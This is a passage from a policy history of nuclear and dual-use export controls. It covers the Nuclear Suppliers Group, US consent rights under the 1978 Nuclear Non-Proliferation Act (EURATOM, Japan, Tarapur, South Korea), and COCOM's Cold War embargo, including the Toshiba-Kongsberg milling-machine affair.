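China's argument depends on the text of the 2003 agreement, which is not public. The exception covers the later reactors if the agreement names them, but if it only promises cooperation in general terms, China's reading would allow almost unlimited sales. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so the dispute is about Pakistan's other facilities, which inspectors cannot visit.

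The consensus rule did little to help members who objected to exports that a supplier said the existing rules allowed. The United States had needed every member's consent to trade openly with India, but China could act on its own interpretation of an existing rule and block any formal finding against it. Earlier, when Russia prepared to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors under the safety exception, 32 of the 34 members at the time objected, but Russia sent the fuel anyway in 2001.

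### The block on India's membership

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. China opposed India's admission at that year's plenary in Seoul, arguing that members should belong to the NPT and that the group should first agree on a policy for all applicants outside the treaty. Several other governments also wanted general criteria before considering India.

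The question is still open ten years later. Brockmann and Héau note in *The multilateral export control regimes* that no state has joined since 2013 and that the United States publicly backed India's application again in June 2023. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" during a visit by India's prime minister, Tribune reported in *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026).

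India already has access to civil nuclear trade through the 2008 exemption. Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would also give it a say over the rules and a veto. India could then block Pakistan's admission indefinitely, which helps explain why China, Pakistan's closest partner, has resisted India's membership.

### Working with Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 left the NSG with two members at war and most of the others supporting one side. The next two plenaries, in Warsaw in 2022 and Buenos Aires in 2023, ended without an agreed public statement. Chairs have published their own accounts instead. After the Cape Town plenary, for example, South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation presented the outcome in the chair's name in *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

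The group continued its technical work. In 2022 members adjusted the controls on flow-forming machines, which can make centrifuge rotors, to match the sizes of the centrifuges already on the list, according to Brockmann, in *The multilateral export control regimes*. In 2023 they added three new processes for making heavy water to the trigger list, but narrowed the controls on heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite to material for reactors. Speaking for the group at the NPT review conference, Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, said that in 2024 members completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice and decided that the special arrangements for enrichment exports needed no change.

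SIPRI's researchers warned in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new list items in the groups to which it belongs, including the NSG. Their specific examples come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where members discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors that some governments and the EU then adopted on their own. Russia has not blocked everything in the NSG, as the heavy-water additions of 2023 show, but outsiders cannot tell how many other proposals it stopped there or how many its partners never made because they expected a veto.

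Russia has a clear reason to resist longer lists. Brockmann notes that the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine based their wartime trade restrictions partly on the groups' lists. A new entry may therefore become another item that Russia cannot buy. The incentive is probably weaker for specialised nuclear equipment, which Russia makes and exports itself.

### The charge of discrimination

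Russia publicly praises the nuclear groups. At the 2026 NPT review conference, its delegate said that the work of the NSG and the Zangger Committee had "proven in practice" that suppliers could agree on controls "on a non-discriminatory basis". The same speech, which the Russian mission published as *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, condemned the United States and Israel for bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations had published an earlier statement praising the groups in almost the same words. The praise suggests that Russia still values the groups despite its conflict with other members, though as a supplier with a veto, it has little reason to complain of discrimination.

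Many customer states object to the supplier groups' restrictions. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, argues that the restrictions are inconsistent with this promise. It wants universal agreements negotiated by all states instead of rules written by a group of suppliers. China has taken up the complaint while remaining in the NSG, sponsoring UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that, according to SIPRI, criticised "undue" restrictions on peaceful trade.

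The NSG's reply rests on its claim that members rarely refuse NPT parties. Outsiders cannot check this because the group does not collect or publish figures on approvals and refusals, as Maletta and colleagues point out. The closest published data come from the EU, whose members refused 813 licences for dual-use exports of all kinds in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of the EU's total exports to other countries. These data support the claim that refusals are rare, but they do not separate nuclear items from others and they leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. They also count only the value of the refused item, although its absence can hold up a project worth far more.

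Members also argue that the lists help other governments, few of which could keep track of nuclear technology on their own. The NSG's chair reported in 2015 that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists. Six states outside the group, including India, Israel and Pakistan, have told the IAEA that they follow the NSG's guidelines. Maletta and colleagues add that a UN body working by consensus would probably take even longer to decide.

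None of this resolves the complaint about double standards, which Pakistan has pressed over India's treatment. Even if the group's members hardly ever refuse an NPT party, they gave India access to nuclear trade without the full inspection they require of every NPT party without nuclear weapons.

### Research on whether supply controls worked

Maletta and colleagues reviewed several studies of why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power stations, including one covering 166 countries. The studies mostly point to domestic politics and economics, as well as shocks such as nuclear accidents, and tend not to highlight export controls. This weakens the claim that the NSG has held back nuclear power in developing countries, although the studies were not designed to measure the group's effect.

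Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower and less successful since the 1970s. Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, compared programmes from different periods and attributed much of the change to bad management. He argued that leaders who interfered with their scientists did more damage to their own projects than foreign suppliers did by restricting exports.

Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) gives supply controls more credit, arguing that their most important effects on the course of weapons programmes are indirect. A state that cannot buy a complete plant has to build one itself or collect the parts illegally. Both take longer and cost more, and the delay gives its leaders time to lose interest or other governments time to intervene. Pakistan's case partly fits this argument. After France cancelled the reprocessing plant, Pakistan relied on centrifuges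 and had to assemble its equipment piece by piece, but the delay did not stop it from getting the bomb. Koch's explanation is also hard to separate from Hymans's, because a badly run programme is likely to cope badly with a shortage of imports.

R. Scott Kemp questioned whether controls could stop centrifuge programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied the technology and history of past programmes and found that small teams had developed workable centrifuges with modest resources. He concluded that many states, including developing ones, could now build simple centrifuges without significant foreign help, and that preventing proliferation would depend more on their motives than on their access to equipment.

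Koch studied what controls did to actual programmes, and Kemp what a state could do without imports. Pakistan, Iran and Libya chose to import centrifuge designs or parts, which gave suppliers a chance to slow them down. A programme that took the route Kemp described would offer fewer such chances. It would also be harder to detect, because it would make fewer purchases abroad. Britain recognised Pakistan's centrifuge programme because Pakistan tried to buy inverters.

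## US consent rights over nuclear material abroad

The NSG's members set conditions at the time of a sale and rely mostly on the buyer's promises afterwards. The United States also claims a continuing say over nuclear material after export. It can refuse to let a customer extract plutonium from used fuel, enrich uranium further or send either to a third country, so a shipment of used fuel from Japan to Britain may need US approval. These consent rights reach as far as US chip controls do, but they rest on agreements customer governments have signed, whereas the chip rules apply directly to foreign companies.

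In 1978 Congress made consent rights a general condition of nuclear trade, while France was still blocking full-scope safeguards in the NSG. The House passed the bill 411 to 0 and the Senate passed it 88 to 3.

### What the 1978 Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) allows exports of reactors, uranium and sensitive technology to a country without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities. The condition took full effect in March 1980. The president can waive it if refusing an export would seriously harm US security or non-proliferation aims, but Congress then has 60 days to object. The condition is looser than the NPT in one respect, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office. A party to the NPT promises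 to keep its safeguards in future, while the Act requires only that they be in place on the day of the export.

Consent rights are a separate condition of export. The customer must first accept that it needs US approval to retransfer the material or to reprocess it, which means chemically separating plutonium from used fuel. Another clause requires US approval to enrich the material after export, unless an agreement with the customer already allows it.

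The Act also lists nine terms for new cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements after the section of US law that governs them. Safeguards must continue even if the agreement ends, and the United States can demand its exports back if the customer explodes a nuclear device. The customer also needs US approval for any place where it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Many older agreements lacked some of these terms, so Congress ordered the president to start renegotiating those agreements immediately and to "vigorously seek" the same terms for material already abroad. The Act set no deadline and no penalty for customers who declined. It let cooperation continue under the old agreements, but exports to those customers still had to meet the new conditions. US law could therefore prohibit exports promised under an agreement that was still in force.

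The secretary of energy decides on requests for consent, with the agreement of the secretary of state. For reprocessing, the energy secretary must also send Congress the reasons for approval and wait 15 days. The main test is whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the customer could turn the material into a bomb.

### How obligations follow the material

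Suppose a country without nuclear weapons buys 20 tonnes of enriched uranium from the United States and burns it in a reactor of its own design. The used fuel contains roughly 1 per cent plutonium, or 200 kilograms, which is enough for about 25 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. US rights extend to material "produced through the use" of US exports, so the plutonium is "US-obligated", like the uranium it came from.

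The country now wants a British plant to separate the plutonium so that it can use it as reactor fuel.

| Step | US approval needed |
|---|---|
| Send the used fuel to Britain | Consent to retransfer, which also requires the receiving side to accept the US conditions |
| Separate the plutonium | Consent to reprocessing |
| Bring the plutonium home | A new consent to retransfer, with a report to Congress because the amount exceeds 500 grams |
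| Store the plutonium and make it into fuel | Under an agreement with the 1978 terms, approval of the storage site and of the change in form |
| Reprocess that fuel after use | Consent again, because the new plutonium also derives from US material |

The United States used the gap between these steps to postpone difficult decisions. By February 1981 it had approved 22 requests under the Act from Japan, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to send used fuel to Britain and France. GAO reported that the fuel would yield about 3,500 kilograms of plutonium. Each approval deferred the decision on whether the plutonium could be returned.

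US consent rights can depend on the origin of the reactor as well as the fuel. If the same country burned Australian uranium in an American reactor, the United States would have no say over reprocessing under most agreements from before 1978, but it would under an agreement with the new terms. If neither the fuel nor the reactor had any American connection, the United States would have no claim. Customers could therefore avoid future obligations by buying elsewhere, much as satellite makers later did by leaving out US parts.

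Several suppliers can hold consent rights over the same material. If Australia mines uranium and the United States enriches it, a customer may need consent from both governments before reprocessing it. Australia and Canada also insisted on reciprocal rights in their revised agreements, so the United States accepted conditions on the uranium it imported from them.

### EURATOM: refusal, exemption and advance consent

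Members of the European Community conducted their nuclear trade through the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM). Its agreements with the United States, which dated from 1958 to 1960, included no general US right to approve reprocessing. Congress offered EURATOM a two-year exemption from the new requirement if it agreed within a month to renegotiate. EURATOM declined, and US nuclear exports to it stopped in the spring of 1978.

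In July EURATOM offered to "discuss" the agreements if talks on reprocessing waited for the results of Carter's international fuel-cycle study. The United States accepted and exports resumed. The study ended in February 1980, but EURATOM still did not agree to formal negotiations. The president then had to renew EURATOM's exemption every year. GAO thought the annual decision irritated allies without serving a useful purpose and recommended abolishing it.

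EURATOM had strong reasons to resist. France and Britain sold reprocessing to other countries, and one estimate put the value of European contracts over the following decade at almost $3 billion, including transport. European governments also objected that Congress had changed the terms on its own.

The expiry of the old agreements eventually forced a settlement. President Clinton's *Message to the Congress on Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM* (1995) gave the expiry date as 31 December 1995. The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996, after a gap of more than three months. According to CORDIS's *Commission concludes nuclear cooperation agreement with USA*, an EU summary, it freely allows enrichment up to 20 per cent and gives "generic programmatic consent" to reprocessing in listed plants. Such advance consent covers a whole programme for years, so the customer does not have to apply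 for each batch of fuel.

The United States got the consent right that Congress had demanded, but only by agreeing in advance to most of what EURATOM wanted to do. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, justified this advance consent by citing the EURATOM members' non-proliferation record, advanced industry and close ties with the United States. The official record of the *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (EURATOM and United States, 1996) lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the agreement's initial term, after which it continues for five years at a time unless one side gives notice.

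### Japan's Tokai plant

Japan was in a weaker position because its existing agreement required US approval for reprocessing. It had built a pilot plant at Tokai and was ready to start it in 1977, just as Carter called for an indefinite halt to commercial reprocessing in the United States. Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on countries that already had such plants, including Japan. In September 1977, before Congress passed the Act, the United States approved reprocessing 99 tonnes of fuel at Tokai over two years.

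By 1981 the United States had extended the approval three times and raised the limit to 149 tonnes. Japan could run the plant but had to keep asking for permission, while EURATOM's members could reprocess American fuel within the Community without it. For fuel going to Europe, US officials normally wanted proof that the customer was running out of storage space, and they described approval as a "last resort". Japan regarded this treatment as discriminatory. The short permits also made it hard to plan a nuclear industry. GAO recommended dropping the requirement to prove a physical need.

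A new US-Japanese agreement took effect in July 1988 and replaced the case-by-case permits with advance consent for listed plants. The United States kept a right to suspend this consent in serious cases. Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Advance consent removed much of the resentment, but under it the United States could no longer slow the growth of the stockpile simply by withholding the next permit.

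### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station, which American companies built. Tarapur was under safeguards, but India refused to place all its other facilities under them. The 1978 Act therefore prohibited further fuel exports once the grace period ended, unless the president granted a waiver. India argued that withholding the fuel would break the 1963 agreement.

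In May 1980 the NRC refused to license two fuel shipments, and Carter overruled it the next month. Under the Act, Congress could stop the shipments only if both chambers passed a resolution against them. The House passed one by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate rejected it by 48 to 46, and the shipments went ahead.

As a long-term solution, the United States and India agreed in 1982 that France would supply the fuel. Safeguards at Tarapur continued. France did not yet require full-scope safeguards, so India kept its reactors running without accepting the American condition, and the United States avoided breaking either its law or its promise of fuel. For decades the two countries disputed the right to reprocess the used fuel. In 2010, after the NSG's exemption for India, the United States gave advance consent for reprocessing US-obligated fuel at new plants under IAEA safeguards.

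### Did customers turn to other suppliers?

The United States held almost all of the world enrichment market until the mid-1970s. Much of the damage to its position came before the Act. In 1974 it stopped accepting new enrichment orders because it lacked capacity, and did not resume for almost four years. Most foreign users had no other known source of future fuel. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were already developing a joint enrichment business, and France was planning a plant with foreign partners. The Soviet Union also signed contracts with Western European customers.

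By 1981 US enrichment plants were running at about 40 per cent of capacity. GAO expected foreign plants could soon meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the United States. Energy Department officials said some customers had cited the Act's effect on export licences when they ended their contracts. These statements are direct evidence that the Act mattered, but the same customers also wanted more than one supplier, and slower growth in nuclear power had created a global surplus of enrichment capacity.

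The figures for reactor exports show a similar sequence. They measure generating capacity sold outside the communist countries.

| Period | US share of reactor exports |
|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 39% |

Most of the fall came before Congress passed the Act. The totals are also small, with only 12 reactors sold by all suppliers in the three years after 1978. Spain chose German reactors partly because the financing was better, while Romania and Argentina ordered a type that American companies did not make. Some of the new competitors had learned the technology under licence from US companies.

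However, the United States had already lost business by demanding consent rights. Iran ordered six reactors from France and West Germany between 1975 and 1977 while rejecting an American veto on reprocessing. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, found that US officials had worried that strict terms would drive the Shah to less demanding suppliers. The officials offered to buy back the used fuel, but the United States and Iran never signed an agreement.

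The clearest loss under the Act was in Argentina. The American company Combustion Engineering was a leading candidate for a contract for a reactor vessel and components, but Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards. A German company won the work, which industry officials valued at $60 million. The German sale undercut the American safeguards condition, since Argentina could get the equipment without changing its policy at the time.

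GAO concluded that the Act put US companies at some disadvantage, but it could not measure how much. It also noted that the end of the American monopoly on enrichment had a benefit, because customers who could choose between several suppliers had a weaker case for building their own plants.

### Broken promise or common standard?

Critics accused the United States of changing the terms after customers had committed themselves. A country that has built a reactor around American fuel cannot easily switch suppliers, so a new export condition can have the same effect as changing the original contract. India had the strongest grounds for complaint, because it had a specific supply agreement and had not promised to accept full-scope safeguards. EURATOM suffered less, since its supplies stopped for only a few months and its exemption lasted until the old agreements expired. By January 1981 the United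 States had revised its agreements with only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, while 17 countries and EURATOM still had their old ones.

The Act's defenders can reply that some country had to adopt the stricter rule first, and that the NSG followed in 1992. The Act also made it difficult for a president to drop the rule to help exports, which gave the United States a commercial reason to persuade its competitors to adopt it.

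The sequence does not prove that the Act caused the NSG's decision. Canada had begun withholding uranium from customers without full-scope safeguards in 1977, and Stewart attributes the NSG's delay mainly to France. The Act probably helped by keeping the safeguards condition in force in a major supplier until the others were ready to adopt it. The NSG did not adopt the whole American system. Its guidelines encourage suppliers to seek a say over the reprocessing of weapons-usable material but do not make this a general condition of sale.

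### South Korean reactors and the agreements of 2025 and 2026

US claims also cover technology. The 1978 Act rewrote a rule that forbids anyone to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, "directly or indirectly", without US authorisation. Because power reactors produce plutonium, the Energy Department applies the rule to exports of reactor technology. In October 2022 the American company Westinghouse sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP). Westinghouse argued that KHNP's APR1400 reactor contained technology Westinghouse had inherited from Combustion Engineering, and that KHNP therefore needed US approval to sell the reactor to countries such as Poland and the Czech Republic.

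An American court dismissed the case in September 2023 because only the government could enforce the rule. It did not decide whether the reactor contained controlled technology. KHNP still faced the risk that the US government would object, and it settled with Westinghouse in January 2025. South Korean media later reported that KHNP had agreed to buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor it exported and to pay $175 million in licence fees.

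The two countries have since grown closer. In October 2026 World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) described a $120 billion framework for building six Westinghouse and two South Korean reactors in the United States. Later that month a US official said in Seoul that the countries' 123 agreement did not prevent South Korean companies from taking part in nuclear projects. According to Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, the official called the conditions on exported technology standard export control. The United States has therefore welcomed South Korean reactors while keeping its claim over the technology.

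South Korea also wants wider rights over fuel. When negotiating its 2015 agreement, it sought advance US consent for enrichment and reprocessing but did not get it. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reported that Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump agreed at an October 2025 summit to work towards wider rights, and that formal talks on the summit's agreements began in June 2026. By July progress was much slower than expected, according to 유 (2026) in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*, a column for the South Korean news agency Newspim.

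On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year joint study. The next day Trump made the deal depend on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel (Kim, 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korea*). The Korea Times complained in an editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), that the United States was willing to consider for Saudi Arabia what it had long refused South Korea.

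The Saudi terms could also affect the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement. American supporters of that promise called it the "gold standard" for later agreements. But the Emirates obtained the right to ask for new terms if the United States offered another country in the Middle East a better deal.

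## How COCOM set and enforced its embargo lists

The United States could impose consent rights because its customers wanted American uranium and reactors. It had less influence over what reached the Soviet Union, which could buy many advanced goods from Western Europe or Japan. An embargo therefore required the other suppliers' cooperation, and from 1950 to 1994 they met with the United States in COCOM to agree on what not to sell.

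### A gentlemen's agreement

The United States, Britain and France agreed on the general policy before approaching other European governments, several of which doubted that the embargo was legal. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, the founders completed the framework in November 1949 and probably never wrote it down. COCOM began with seven members: the three founders, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Denmark, Norway and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Greece, Japan and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia brought the total to seventeen in the 1980s.

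Secrecy protected member governments from opposition at home. In 1968 a British member of parliament asked what the United States had done to stop British computer sales to Eastern Europe. The minister, Tony Benn, replied that it "would not be appropriate" to reveal the position of individual countries (Hansard, 1968). West German officials thought a formal treaty would probably destroy COCOM, because governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments and France would not acknowledge it publicly.

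In the early years the United States could also use its aid to press the other members. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but it never did. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

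### Three lists and a veto

COCOM kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three parts. They agreed not to sell goods in the first part without COCOM's permission. They could sell limited quantities of goods in the second part, and could sell goods in the third if they monitored the use and reported the sale.

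By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 in July 1958 and stood at about 150 through most of the 1970s. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of machines.

The members reviewed the list every few years. Governments submitted proposals at least four months in advance, others replied with counterproposals, and delegates worked through them in two rounds. Any member could block an addition or a removal. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) supported the veto on additions but not on removals. One government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and those governments might then enforce it carelessly.

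The veto also led the United States to look for other forums. In 1962 it wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would block it in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO decision and the pipeline was finished only about a year late.

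### An exception request, from application to refusal

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it sent an exception request to COCOM's headquarters in Paris, where delegates met every week. The sale needed every member's consent. Officials in each capital considered the item's technical features, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get the item elsewhere. They had 18 days to answer and could take two more weeks if they needed longer. After that, the requesting government could grant further extensions a week at a time.

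*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a 1976 request by the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, to export ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It then changed its mind on the grounds that France could supply similar presses, and sent the request to COCOM. Investigators found that French presses had already gone to the Soviet Union without COCOM's approval. But France never admitted the sales, so COCOM refused the request and Cyril Bath lost the order.

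Most requests succeeded. The United States wanted the strictest embargo, but the Office of Technology Assessment's figures also show that American exporters accounted for about half of the approvals, partly because American companies led the world in computers.

| Period | Exceptions approved | American exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1975 | 4,423 | 2,178 |
| 1976 | 884 | 432 |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 |
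| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 |

In 1977 COCOM refused only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. The United States was also the slowest to answer. Its review could pass through three levels of committee, and some of its officials did not know that COCOM had deadlines. Other governments suspected it of delaying their sales to help American companies. A National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none.

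After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, COCOM's members agreed to stop granting exceptions for Soviet purchases of goods under the general embargo. China later replaced the Soviet Union as the main destination in American requests for exceptions.

A government could proceed with a sale that COCOM had refused by declaring a national interest. A US official counted about 12 such cases in COCOM's first 30 years. More often, a government that expected objections did not submit the sale, or settled it privately with other leaders.

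### How the limits on computers moved

Computers made up more than half of approved exceptions in each year from 1974 to 1977. They were hard to control because the same machine could run a payroll or help design a missile, and because a model might be advanced when COCOM listed it but soon became ordinary.

One dispute concerned the sale of two British computers, ICL 1906As worth over £5 million, to a Soviet institute of high-energy physics at Serpukhov. The United States objected, which was formally a veto, and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the sale with President Richard Nixon in December 1970. Officials were still discussing it in January. After negotiations over how the buyer would use the machines, the United States had withdrawn its objection by July, with conditions to be written into the contract, as Heath told parliament (Hansard, 1971).

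Officials compared computers by their processing data rate, the speed at which they handled data in bits per second. The memorandum *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries* reports that in the first half of the 1970s the US president raised the limit for exports under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. By 1985 COCOM members had 30 days to review a sale of a computer rated between 28 million and 48 million, and were expected to favour the sale if the buyer was suitable. A computer above that range needed a full exception (*Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*). These limits applied to different procedures and are not directly comparable, but they show that members gradually accepted sales of faster machines.

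The United States often accepted the change later than others. Lind and Mastanduno recall that in the 1980s its Defense Department still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. COCOM took ten years to agree on a compromise that removed the less powerful computers from the list.

The United States also lost sales by going beyond COCOM's rules. In July 1978 President Carter refused to license the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, in response to Soviet treatment of dissidents. Carter reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French company eventually got the contract.

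### National enforcement

COCOM had no inspectors, so each government relied on its own customs officers, police and courts to enforce the lists. The main safeguards were documents, such as certificates from an importer's government that goods had arrived and that the importer would not send them on without permission. Officials could also ask who would use the goods and for what.

Members put very different amounts of effort into enforcement. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department had 488 in its licensing office alone. COCOM's own secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. The National Academies considered exports to countries outside COCOM the weakest part of the system, because few members checked what happened to the goods there. The United States tried to compensate by requiring its own licences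 for re-exports, which offended its allies.

### What the Soviet Union obtained and what it could use

The Soviet Union bought Western technology legally where it could and stole or smuggled much of the rest. In 1963 the KGB set up a unit called Directorate T to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working on this. A former engineer in the directorate gave the West the Farewell documents, which showed the scale of the effort.

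The US Defense Department used these papers to estimate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead had shrunk steadily, it would have been about nine years in 1978. But that year Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of only two to five years. The two estimates may have measured different things, and both came from officials in a department that generally favoured strict controls.

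Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, found that Soviet industry was poor at absorbing it. In the chemical industry, imported Western plants left Soviet managers dependent on further imports. At one plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many times to turn the valve and in which direction. A Soviet manager's success depended on meeting production quotas, so stopping work to try a new process was risky and brought little reward.

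Soviet engineers copied IBM's 360 and 370 mainframes and the Apple II, but American companies were developing newer machines in the meantime. Galeev and Sastry found in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Soviet organisations competed with one another for Western machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

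Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than COCOM did. Hanson nevertheless thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The two views are compatible because a country that cannot build on what it imports has to keep importing, which makes each delay more harmful.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

In 1979 or 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked the small Japanese trading company Wako Koeki to find machines for cutting large propellers. Wako Koeki introduced Tekmashimport to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba owned just over half the shares. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for about $17 million. They were two storeys high and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. To cut complicated curves, they could control movement along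 nine axes at once, while COCOM's limit was two.

The buyers wanted Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, to supply the computers that guided the cutting. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, puts the value of Kongsberg's contract at about $2 million.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity facility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg said its controllers were a two-axis version. The companies reduced the machines' capabilities, and Kongsberg employees restored them after the machines reached Leningrad (The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, 1987). The machines went to the Baltic Shipyard. Customs officers in Japan and Norway could not check such equipment and relied on the companies' papers.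 Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis milling machines for $10.7 million, describing them as drilling machines.

In December 1985 a former employee of Wako Koeki, Hitori Kumagai, wrote to COCOM about the first sale. American officials raised the matter with Japan twice in 1986. Japan denied the sale both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba, according to a CIA officer's account, *The Toshiba Case* (1990). The United States then presented evidence at a COCOM meeting in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan did so only after newspapers reported the story that spring. By then Toshiba Machine employees had destroyed documents.

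Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most could control three axes, only one more than the rules allowed. Wicken explains that Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and that many European engineers thought COCOM's rules existed to protect American industry. The official count of exceptions left out illegal sales like these, so it is a poor measure of what members' companies sold.

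Toshiba replied that a French company, Forest Line, had sold similar machines first. Toshiba's lawyers reported in September 1987 that its employees had seen Forest Line milling machines on a visit to the Soviet Union in 1983. Managers at Forest Line's parent company said they knew of no such sale, but did not rule out one in the 1970s (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). Norwegian police later named Forest Line among several European companies that had conspired to divert technology (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*).

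According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned of the French sales. France defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits and that COCOM "did not work very well". Toshiba's decision follows the logic of undercutting, since another refusal would not have kept such machines from the Soviet Union.

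### Penalties in the United States, Japan and Norway

The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which threatened sales of more than $2 billion a year. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions and preferred to work with allies to improve COCOM. The law Congress passed in August 1988 was narrower than the Senate's proposal. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and stopped the US government from buying from them or their parent companies, with some exceptions.

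Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million (King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*, 2014). A Japanese court convicted the company, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking COCOM's rules from three years to five, and planned to double its export inspectors to 80. More fundamentally, it allowed MITI to restrict exports for international security reasons, where previously the ministry could do so only on economic grounds (National Academies).

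Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The government also proposed extending the time limit for prosecuting export offences from two years to ten.

The threat to Toshiba's American sales probably did more to change Japanese law than COCOM's rules had, though Japan began its reforms before Congress agreed on a penalty.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

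Quieter propellers make submarines harder to find. American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to recover its advantage. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that it was hard to measure.

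US government sources answered Toshiba's point about the French machines by saying that the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived. Researchers at Norway's defence research institute thought the change was more gradual, with Soviet submarine noise falling by about half every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years without any single breakthrough. Some of the quieter classes also entered service before the Leningrad machines could have affected them.

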